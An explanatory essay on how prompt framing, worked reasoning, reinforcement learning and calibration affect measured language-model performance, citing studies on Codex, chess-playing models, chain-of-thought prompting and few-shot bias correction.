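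Gwern blames AI Dungeon, whose makers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, many of them badly written. The model tended to continue in that style, so a player had to begin with careful, descriptive writing to get better output. But the game also differed in ways unrelated to style, since it showed the model only about the last thousand tokens and used GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom prompt.

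Chance also explains some of the gap. If you pick questions because a system failed them once, and its answers are partly random, it will get some right on a second try even if nothing has changed. GPT-3 could get the same question right with one setting and wrong with another. In one case, it correctly said a child was born in Barcelona, where the mother was, but with a different setting it said Tokyo, where only the father was. Marcus and Davis themselves call the totals "essentially meaningless", since the set also includes repeats and near-duplicates.

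Many of the questions are in the second person because AI Dungeon worked better that way. In one, you add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, feel very thirsty, and drink it. In GPT-3's continuation, you die. Marcus and Davis took this to mean that GPT-3 treated grape juice as poisonous. But a story that mentions in passing that you can't smell your drink usually ends in a poisoning, and in one run GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you drink. That suggests it was completing a cautionary tale, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3 would have answered correctly if asked directly.

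### Worse code after buggy code

Programs are a better test than stories because a computer can check whether they work. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on public code, without training it to follow instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested whether Codex would write worse code when the prompt contained bad code.

The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with a description of a function and tests for checking it. For 30 of these, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. Before each problem, Codex's prompt included three other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or none.

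Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The weights and the problems were the same, so it was evidently capable of better. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with good ones, so the ordinary zero-shot score underestimated its ability too.

The gap between performance after buggy prompts and after bug-free ones grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy prompts. The mixture account predicts the wider gap because a larger model is better both at programming and at recognizing what kind of file it is completing. A buggy prompt can therefore suppress more of its ability,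 and it matches the quality of the file more accurately.

Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the bugs had simply confused the model, because public code is full of such mistakes and Codex had been trained on many of them. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not measure what Codex inferred about the author.

A later result looks more dramatic but supports the account less. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the suspicious code inside the function that the model had to finish. Success rates for four models fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, below the 4–9% they achieved when writing the function from scratch. Here the models had to work around the problem, not just ignore a bad example. The researchers conjecture that the models missed the small change and completed the usual pattern. If so, they failed because the bug influenced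 them too little, whereas the bugs in Codex's examples seem to have influenced its output.

### Grandmasters in the header

Chess offers a finer measure of skill. Players record games in Portable Game Notation, a text format with a header about the event and players, followed by the moves. The web contains a great many of these records, so a base model can play by continuing one. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used this header, along with a line recording the result as a draw:

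```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

Elo is the standard rating of chess strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting each draw as half a win. Given the text above, the model supplies Black's reply. The user adds that reply and White's next move to the record, then runs the model again.

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It had some instruction tuning, so it wasn't a base model, but it continued plain text rather than chatting. Slatton (2023) prompted it with a game record styled like a grandmaster's and estimated its strength at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. It beat the chess engine Stockfish on a setting he rated at 1700 and lost to one he rated at 2000. Another user in the same discussion had it play 180 games and found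 that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

GPT-4, the newer and generally more capable chat model, did much worse. Slatton gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room for a chain of thought, but it still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Anyone who had tested only the chat models would have concluded that OpenAI's language models couldn't play chess.

The evidence suggests that the grandmasters' names didn't cause the improvement. Carlini thought that the names and ratings didn't matter much, though he ran no comparison. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes a test in which every model was told that it was a chess grandmaster, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

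Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarizes a follow-up by the blogger Dynomight, who ran that test. The chat format seemed to cause most of the drop in performance. Given three worked examples and a prompt that made it repeat all the moves so far before choosing one, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that other users had already got ChatGPT to about 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt, though its play tended to break down after 20 to 30 moves. Even after fine-tuning on chess, the chat version of GPT-3.5 chose legal moves less reliably than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

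Willison also quotes an OpenAI paper that reports that the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. If the same was true of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, the grandmaster header would have made little difference, because nearly every game the model had seen was by good players and it would already have tended to predict good moves.

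The moves themselves had a clearer effect. Under a header naming Kasparov and Carlsen, Carlini tried a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. A strong player who wanted to win would punish this. The model brought out its king too, as people tend to do when they play this opening for fun.

He then tested the model on several thousand chess puzzles, giving it two kinds of record leading to the same position. One was the real game, and the other was a legal but absurd sequence of moves, which might include giving away a queen for no reason. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences, although the best move was the same.

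Carlini suggested two explanations. The model might have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak moves. Or the strange sequence might have made it lose track of the pieces, in which case it was less able to find the right move. These explanations have opposite implications for a tester, and his experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

### Looking inside a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, partly separated them. Karvonen trained two small models, with 25 million and 50 million weights, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models, which he called Chess-GPT, learned only to predict the next character of a game record and were never given the rules. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and in a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training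 games by the tenth turn.

Next he looked for an estimate of the players' skill inside the model. At each layer, Chess-GPT represents what it has computed so far as a list of 512 numbers, called activations. Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a model with random weights, so training had produced much of this information. Information about skill helps predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones.

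Karvonen then had the model play Stockfish's weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo, in games that began with 20 random moves. The larger model's win rate, with draws counting as half, fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. When he ran the probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

Finally, he tried to change the estimate with activation steering. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is a direction from "low skill" to "high skill". While the model played, he replaced its activations x at several layers with

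x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes toward low skill. Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games.

| Model and start of game | No change | Pushed toward high skill | Pushed toward low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million weights, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million weights, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
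| 25 million weights, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The probe result alone is only a correlation. The probe had learned just two labels from ordinary games, so it had to assign one of them to these strange games. The push provides causal evidence because Karvonen changed only the activations, in a direction he had worked out from other games, and kept the weights, the random openings and the opponent's strength the same. The win rate rose by 26.5 points. The push consisted of a few fixed lists of numbers, which can't contain good moves for thousands of different positions, so the ability to find those moves must already have been in the weights.

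The push appears to act on the model's estimate of skill. A general improvement in play should also have helped a lot from the normal starting position, where the push added only 2.7 points for the larger model. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training data was stronger than Chess-GPT, so the model was already playing about as well as it could in a normal game. Pushing the other way made it lose most of its games while more than 98% of its moves stayed legal, which looks like weak play rather than a malfunction. A direction taken from the probe itself worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 42.2% after random openings.

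The push recovered half of the 52.9 points that the larger model had lost. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open two explanations for the rest. The model may really be worse at positions unlike those it trained on, in which case no prompt or push would recover the missing points. Or it may have more ability that a better method would reveal. The method is crude, because nothing happens if α is too small and the model produces random characters if it is too large.

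It is also unclear how many points the model could have recovered. Twenty random moves can leave either side with a winning position before the real game starts, which makes the result depend more on luck. Even a model playing at full strength might win less than 69.6% of the time. Testing an ordinary chess program of similar strength from the same positions would provide a useful comparison.

So Carlini's first explanation, that the model infers the player is weak, accounts for at least a large part of Chess-GPT's drop in performance. It is harder to say how far this extends to a general language model, because chess records have a single clear scale of skill and Chess-GPT was trained only on chess.

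### Where framing did not help

List sorting is a counterexample, because presenting the task as fake code did not measurably improve accuracy. An early claim held that base models sorted a list better when the prompt presented the task as Python code than when it gave them solved examples. In a rerun with davinci-002, a later OpenAI base model, accuracy on lists of ten items was about 60% with the Python framing and about 25% with 32 examples. But accuracy was also about 60% with a plain zero-shot prompt, so the gap arose because the examples lowered accuracy. With 200 trials per prompt, the test could have missed a difference of up to about ten points between the Python and zero-shot prompts.

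Mixtral 8x7B, a stronger base model from Mistral, sorted lists of every length about equally well with the plain prompt, the Python framing and the examples. This makes sense if framing works by changing the model's guess about the author. People who write out a sorted list nearly always sort it correctly, so a prompt that suggests a careful author adds little. Chess moves, code and short stories vary far more in quality.

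Developers can also build the cue into training. Chen and colleagues suggested labelling training data by quality and then giving the model the "high quality" label when people use it. Gao and colleagues tested a related method, MeCo, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each document's web address before its text for most of training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way performed as well as one trained normally, using a third less data. Adding an address to the prompt after training could also steer the model. An invented one, factquizmaster.com, improved its answers to common-knowledge questions even though it wasn't in the training data. The model had apparently learned to infer what a source is like from its name, as GPT-3 seems to have done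 with Sabeti's fanfiction.net.

Telling a current chat model that it is an expert has much less effect. *Playing Pretend* (2025), by researchers at the Wharton School, tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject generally made no significant difference to its accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model it was a layperson or a small child often lowered its accuracy.

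## What did "Let's think step by step" add?

The phrase "Let's think step by step" led large models to write out their reasoning before answering, and they then solved many problems they got wrong when answering immediately. In the best-known result, it raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. That model was already instruction-tuned. The original GPT-3, a base model, improved only from 3.3% to 19.0%, though a larger base model from Google gained about 40 points. Current reasoning models write such steps without the phrase. Researchers disagree about whether the training behind this creates new abilities or makes existing ones appear more often.

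### Why it is hard to answer at once

A language model runs the text through a fixed stack of layers once for each token it produces, whether that token finishes a cliché or gives the result of a long calculation. A model that has to answer immediately therefore can't spend longer on a harder problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this was partly why models could write a short program but not predict its output.

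Written steps help because each token the model generates becomes input for the tokens after it. Suppose a model has 100 layers and writes 50 tokens of working before its answer. Producing each token takes a pass through all 100 layers, so the answer can depend on about 5,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 100.

The text also serves as memory. To add 29 and 57 in Nye and colleagues' format, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8. Both steps are easy, and the model can read the carry from the text instead of tracking it internally. This effect differs from context inference, since even the most careful author may fail at a long sum without paper.

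### From dialogues to scratchpads

Users of GPT-3 discovered this in 2020. Reynolds and McDonell credit Zachary Robertson, who led the model through maths problems in a dialogue, and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who, in AI Dungeon, got it to check possible answers one at a time. But a person had to guide the model throughout, which isn't practical for a test with thousands of questions.

Reynolds and McDonell thought GPT-3 had already learned many ways of working through a problem and needed only a signal to use them. They put "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after the question. In one example, f(x) is x times x and the task is to find f(f(3)), which is 81. GPT-3 wrote 27, then correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but repeated 27. The example illustrates their warning that once a model has given an answer, further reasoning tends only to rationalize it. They published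 no accuracy figures for the phrase.

They also had to get a clear answer out of free text, so they inserted "Thus, the correct answer is" and let the model finish the sentence. To decide when to insert the phrase, they tracked the probability the model assigned to it coming next and chose the point where that probability peaked.

Nye and colleagues measured the effect of written working, which they called a "scratchpad". They tested it on base models, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

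| Task | Method | Immediate answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Four examples | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Evaluating polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Predicting the output of simple programs | Three examples | 11 | 26.5 |
| Predicting the output of simple programs | Fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |

The 26.5% depends on a change to the scoring. The last line of the working was supposed to give the value of a variable called "output", but the model kept using the name "v0" from the program. Under the original rule, the model would have scored roughly zero, and a tester who hadn't read the answers might have concluded that scratchpads made it worse.

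Fine-tuning on scratchpads also helped models handle longer sums. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without scratchpads failed completely on nine and ten digits, while those with scratchpads improved steadily as the models got larger. But a model fine-tuned on only 374 human-written programming tasks predicted 10% of outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 5% when it used a scratchpad.

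### Worked examples that show the reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer in an ordinary few-shot prompt. (This is Jason Wei, not the Jerry Wei of the reversed-label experiments.) The method needed no fine-tuning or special notation. In one example, the added reasoning is that Roger started with 5 tennis balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11.

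With eight such examples, Google's largest PaLM model solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, compared with 17.9% with ordinary examples. Accuracy on single-step problems improved very little or fell, as one would expect if the benefit comes from dividing the work into steps.

Wei and colleagues then tested other explanations. To check whether the model just needed more computation, they had it write a row of dots before answering. This did about as well as the ordinary prompt. To check whether the examples helped only by activating relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, and this did no better than the ordinary prompt. The second result also counts against context inference as the main cause, because a page that explains its answers afterwards looks just as carefully written as one that explains them first.

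The dots are a weaker control than they seem. The model wrote only one dot per character in the equation, which is much less text than a full explanation, and its training had done little to teach it to compute anything useful while writing dots. The result shows that extra tokens don't automatically help, but extra computation may still matter.

When the answer was right, the steps were usually sound too. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and found only two that had reached the answer by luck. Of 50 wrong solutions, 23 were nearly right, with a slip such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models".

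### The two-stage prompt

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. Their method uses the model twice:

1. The first prompt gives the question after "Q:" and then "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
2. The second prompt repeats all of this text, including the reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and the software takes the first number it finds.

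Most of the experiments in "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples without worked reasoning raised it only to 33.8% and 15.6%.

Because of the instruction tuning, these figures don't show what the phrase does for a base model. The paper's appendix has results for the original GPT-3 models, and Kojima and colleagues also tested PaLM. The table shows how accuracy changed with model size.

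| Base model | Test | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.3 billion weights | MultiArith | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | MultiArith | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | MultiArith | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | MultiArith | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | GSM8K | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | GSM8K | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

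On MultiArith, the phrase raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1% without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning wasn't necessary for a large gain. But it probably made the phrase more effective on GPT-3, where the base model gained 16 points and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 gained 61. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002 or everything that went into its training.

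Even the improved scores underestimated what the models could do. With eight examples that included written reasoning, the original GPT-3 scored 44.3% on MultiArith, more than twice its score with the phrase. PaLM reached 89.0% when the researchers kept the phrase, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The phrase also sometimes made PaLM produce only blank lines, so some of its failures weren't attempts to solve the problem.

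### Which phrases worked, and where they didn't

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, using text-davinci-002. This is a selection.

| Phrase before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
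| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| *No phrase* | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Irrelevant phrases didn't help, so the gain didn't come from just putting some text before the answer. "First," probably worked because the model continues text, and an answer that starts this way nearly always goes on to list steps. Reynolds and McDonell's phrase from the year before was also among the best. The wording didn't have to be exact, since six of the 16 phrases passed 70%, but a tester who had tried only "Let's think" would have missed 21 points of accuracy.

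The phrase did little on two sets of easy arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. Sometimes the model reached the right answer and then kept calculating. When asked what Melanie spent on three video games, it correctly reached $22.58, then subtracted 4 for the games she already owned and answered $18.58.

It didn't help with common sense either. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where you would probably find a well-used toy car. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house" when the expected answer was "child's room".

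On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase's apparent gain of 42 points came from a bad baseline. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the 12.7% came from ending the prompt with "The answer (Yes or No) is". With a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning and 52.3% with it.

### When a flat trend depends on the prompt

Without the phrase, GPT-3's scores on MultiArith stay between 1% and 4% while the model grows more than 500-fold. Someone extrapolating from those scores would expect little from a bigger model. With the phrase, the largest model scores 19%. Testing the phrase on the three smaller models wouldn't have predicted this jump, because it did almost nothing for them. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with worked examples, which helped only at around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

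BIG-Bench Hard shows how the choice of prompt can affect which tasks look difficult. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun and colleagues built it in 2022 from a collection of more than 200 tasks, keeping 23 on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. But those models had answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. OpenAI's Codex did much better when its prompt contained worked reasoning, mainly on tasks that involve following a procedure, such as evaluating a logical expression.

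The effect of written steps also depends on model size. *UL2* (2022) reports BIG-Bench Hard scores for Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Between the 62-billion-weight and 540-billion-weight models, the score rises from 47.5 to 57.9 with direct answers and from 44.9 to 66.3 with written steps, about twice the gain. A tester who compared the two prompts only on the smaller model would have rejected written steps as harmful, and then underestimated the larger model by more than 8 points.

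Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning in the examples has to be right. They rewrote it to contain nonsense, such as the claim that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019 then today is 11/12/2018, but kept the final answers correct. Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that had no reasoning. Three of the original prompts already contained mistakes, including one that gave −61 times −3 as 123.

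This resembles what Min and colleagues found with random labels. The examples seem to show the model what form its answer should take, and the model supplies most of the logic itself. Schaeffer and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that reasoning explains the gains. Their doubt would be better supported if they had shown that Codex's own steps were nonsense too, but they scored only its final answers and tested only one model.

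BIG-Bench Hard is no longer a demanding test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), its successor, notes that most of the older problems need only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. In one task about shapes, a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle.

### Does reinforcement learning create the reasoning?

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought by default, so asking them for steps adds little. Base models still depend on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on a maths test. But examples can restrict how long a model reasons on harder problems, so for those the developers gave no examples and sampled many answers.

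Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This could teach the model new ways to reason, or it could make the model use its existing ones more often.

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a made-up test of two problems, a base model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

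| Tries (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. The trained models did better on the first try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models overtook them on every maths test. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

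A base model with hundreds of tries could guess some answers correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, which it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Programming tests, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern, although the starting models there weren't base models.

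The base models had no examples to follow, and many of their answers were badly formatted or made no sense. Some of the improvement on the first try may therefore come from learning how to present an answer. In contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one (distillation) raised the whole pass@k curve, which suggests that the model had learned something new.

A high pass@k is of limited use to someone who can't tell which of the 128 answers is right. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) addresses this problem by favoring whole solutions to which the base model assigns high probability, which isn't the same as lowering the temperature.

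Suppose first step A leads to one complete solution, with a probability of 44%, and first step B leads to two, with 28% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities of the first steps, 44% and 56%, and picks B 62% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions instead gives 0.194 for A and 0.078 + 0.078 = 0.157 for B, which makes A the choice 55% of the time. The method can therefore avoid a likely first step that leads only to unlikely solutions.

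There are too many possible solutions to calculate this exactly. Karan and Du's program writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version, and repeats this many times. Karan and Du used the fourth power instead of the square. These are the percentages of problems that two base models from Alibaba's Qwen family answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

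| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

The weights stayed the same and nobody checked the answers for the model, so the result is strong evidence that these base models could reason much better than their ordinary scores suggested. Lowering the temperature alone recovered about two-thirds of the maths improvement from reinforcement learning for the first model and half for the second. The full method uses nearly nine times as many tokens on the maths test. The reinforcement learning used only maths problems, so its lower programming scores are weak evidence of what training on programming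 could do. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares several later versions of the method.

The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks the starting model can't do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of artificial programming puzzles on which a small Qwen model scored zero even with 128 tries per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. A model with a success rate of about 2% on a single puzzle could still fail all 128 tries, but it would be much less likely to do so on every puzzle in the family. The starting model was instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a base model with its trained version.

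Other replies suggest that both sides may be right about different cases. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, by reinforcing the solutions it already produces most often, and may widen that range if training continues long enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

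*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple steps the model can already do. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the task 0.6% of the time, which gives a pass@128 of 54%. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time, and training seems to have made an existing ability more reliable. For a task with twenty such steps, the base model's pass@128 is below 0.5%, while the trained model succeeds 36% of the time on its first try. That looks like a new ability, although training improved each step by the same amount.

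## How much can layout and answer format change a score?

In tests on models from 2019 to 2023, prompt changes that added no information about the task, such as reordering the examples or removing a colon, moved accuracy by anything from almost nothing to more than 80 points. Much of the loss came from biases toward particular answers, which testers could partly correct without training the model. More capable models are usually less sensitive to such changes, but the sensitivity hasn't disappeared. In 2025, one base model's average score on maths tests fell from 38% to zero when researchers put the questions into the wrong chat template.

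### Biases toward particular answers

A typical few-shot classification prompt lists several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and ends with a new review. The software picks the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested ten sets of four examples in every possible order on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. Changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With one pair of examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

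"Calibrate Before Use" found three biases that make GPT-3's accuracy vary with the prompt. The model favored labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words common in its training text. When the prompt gave three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. When it sorted articles into 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test had equal numbers of each.

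The first bias helps explain why one example can be worse than none, since the model often repeated that example's label. On the 14-topic test, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

A biased model may still tell the classes apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, but it gave the truly positive ones a higher probability. The usual 50% cut-off therefore produced many false positives, while a 68% cut-off would have made GPT-3 94% accurate.

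### Correcting the bias

Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimated the bias without any, by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label 50%. They divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "N/A" a 70% probability of being positive and gives a real review 60%.

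| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability for the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the verdict from positive to negative. This makes sense because the review lowered the model's probability of "Positive" from 70% to 60%, which is evidence for "Negative". With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 70%.

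These are average accuracies with four examples in the prompt, before and after this correction, which researchers call calibration.

| Test | GPT-3, 2.7 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43.3 → 71.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 |
| Types of question | 25.8 → 38.6 | 60.2 → 69.7 |
| Film reviews | 59.1 → 79.9 | 93.6 → 94.3 |
| Recalling facts | 35.8 → 37.4 | 62.0 → 61.8 |

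The bias could also hide a difference between models. With no examples in the prompt, the smaller model identified news topics with 44.7% accuracy and the larger with 43.9%. Calibration raised these scores to 63.2% and 73.9%.

The method assumes that every label is equally likely before the model reads the input. If 70% of the reviews really are positive, an initial 70% preference for "positive" is reasonable, and removing it may cause errors. "N/A" also isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, which biases the model toward "yes". *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later methods that use random words from the task in place of "N/A", and others that correct for models' preferences among multiple-choice options.

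### Choosing an order for the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested how the order of the examples in a prompt affects accuracy, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. They used four film reviews as the examples and tried all 24 orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Adding examples raised the scores but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

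Larger models' scores varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation across runs was 10.7 points for the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.6 for the largest. But on a test of whether a sentence is subjective, it was still 7.3 points for the largest model.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without labelled data. They had the model write sample inputs, labelled these using each order, and calculated the entropy of the labels:

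H = −Σ p × log(p),

where p is the share of inputs that received a given label. An order that splits the inputs 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.20, while one that splits them 55 to 45 has 0.69, almost the maximum for two labels. They kept the orders with high entropy.

For a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion weights, choosing the order of the examples without using the true labels raised average accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 84.8%. Choosing the order using the true labels gave 88.9%, so the method achieved most of the gain possible from reordering. Calibration also helped, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders.

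### When the right answer has several wordings

If the software scores each option in a multiple-choice test by the probability of its text, a wrong option can win because its wording is more common. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that understands the question may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that a more common word scores higher.

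Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.4% after the question and 0.05% after the neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.2% and 0.001%. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the question made it only 8 times as likely, compared with 200 times for "whirlpool bath", so the corrected score picks "whirlpool bath".

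Holtzman and colleagues compared this rule with two standard ones on GPT-2 and GPT-3, with no examples in the prompt. The second standard rule averages the log-probability over an option's tokens, so that options aren't penalized for being long. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3.

| Test | Plain probability | Average per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
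| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

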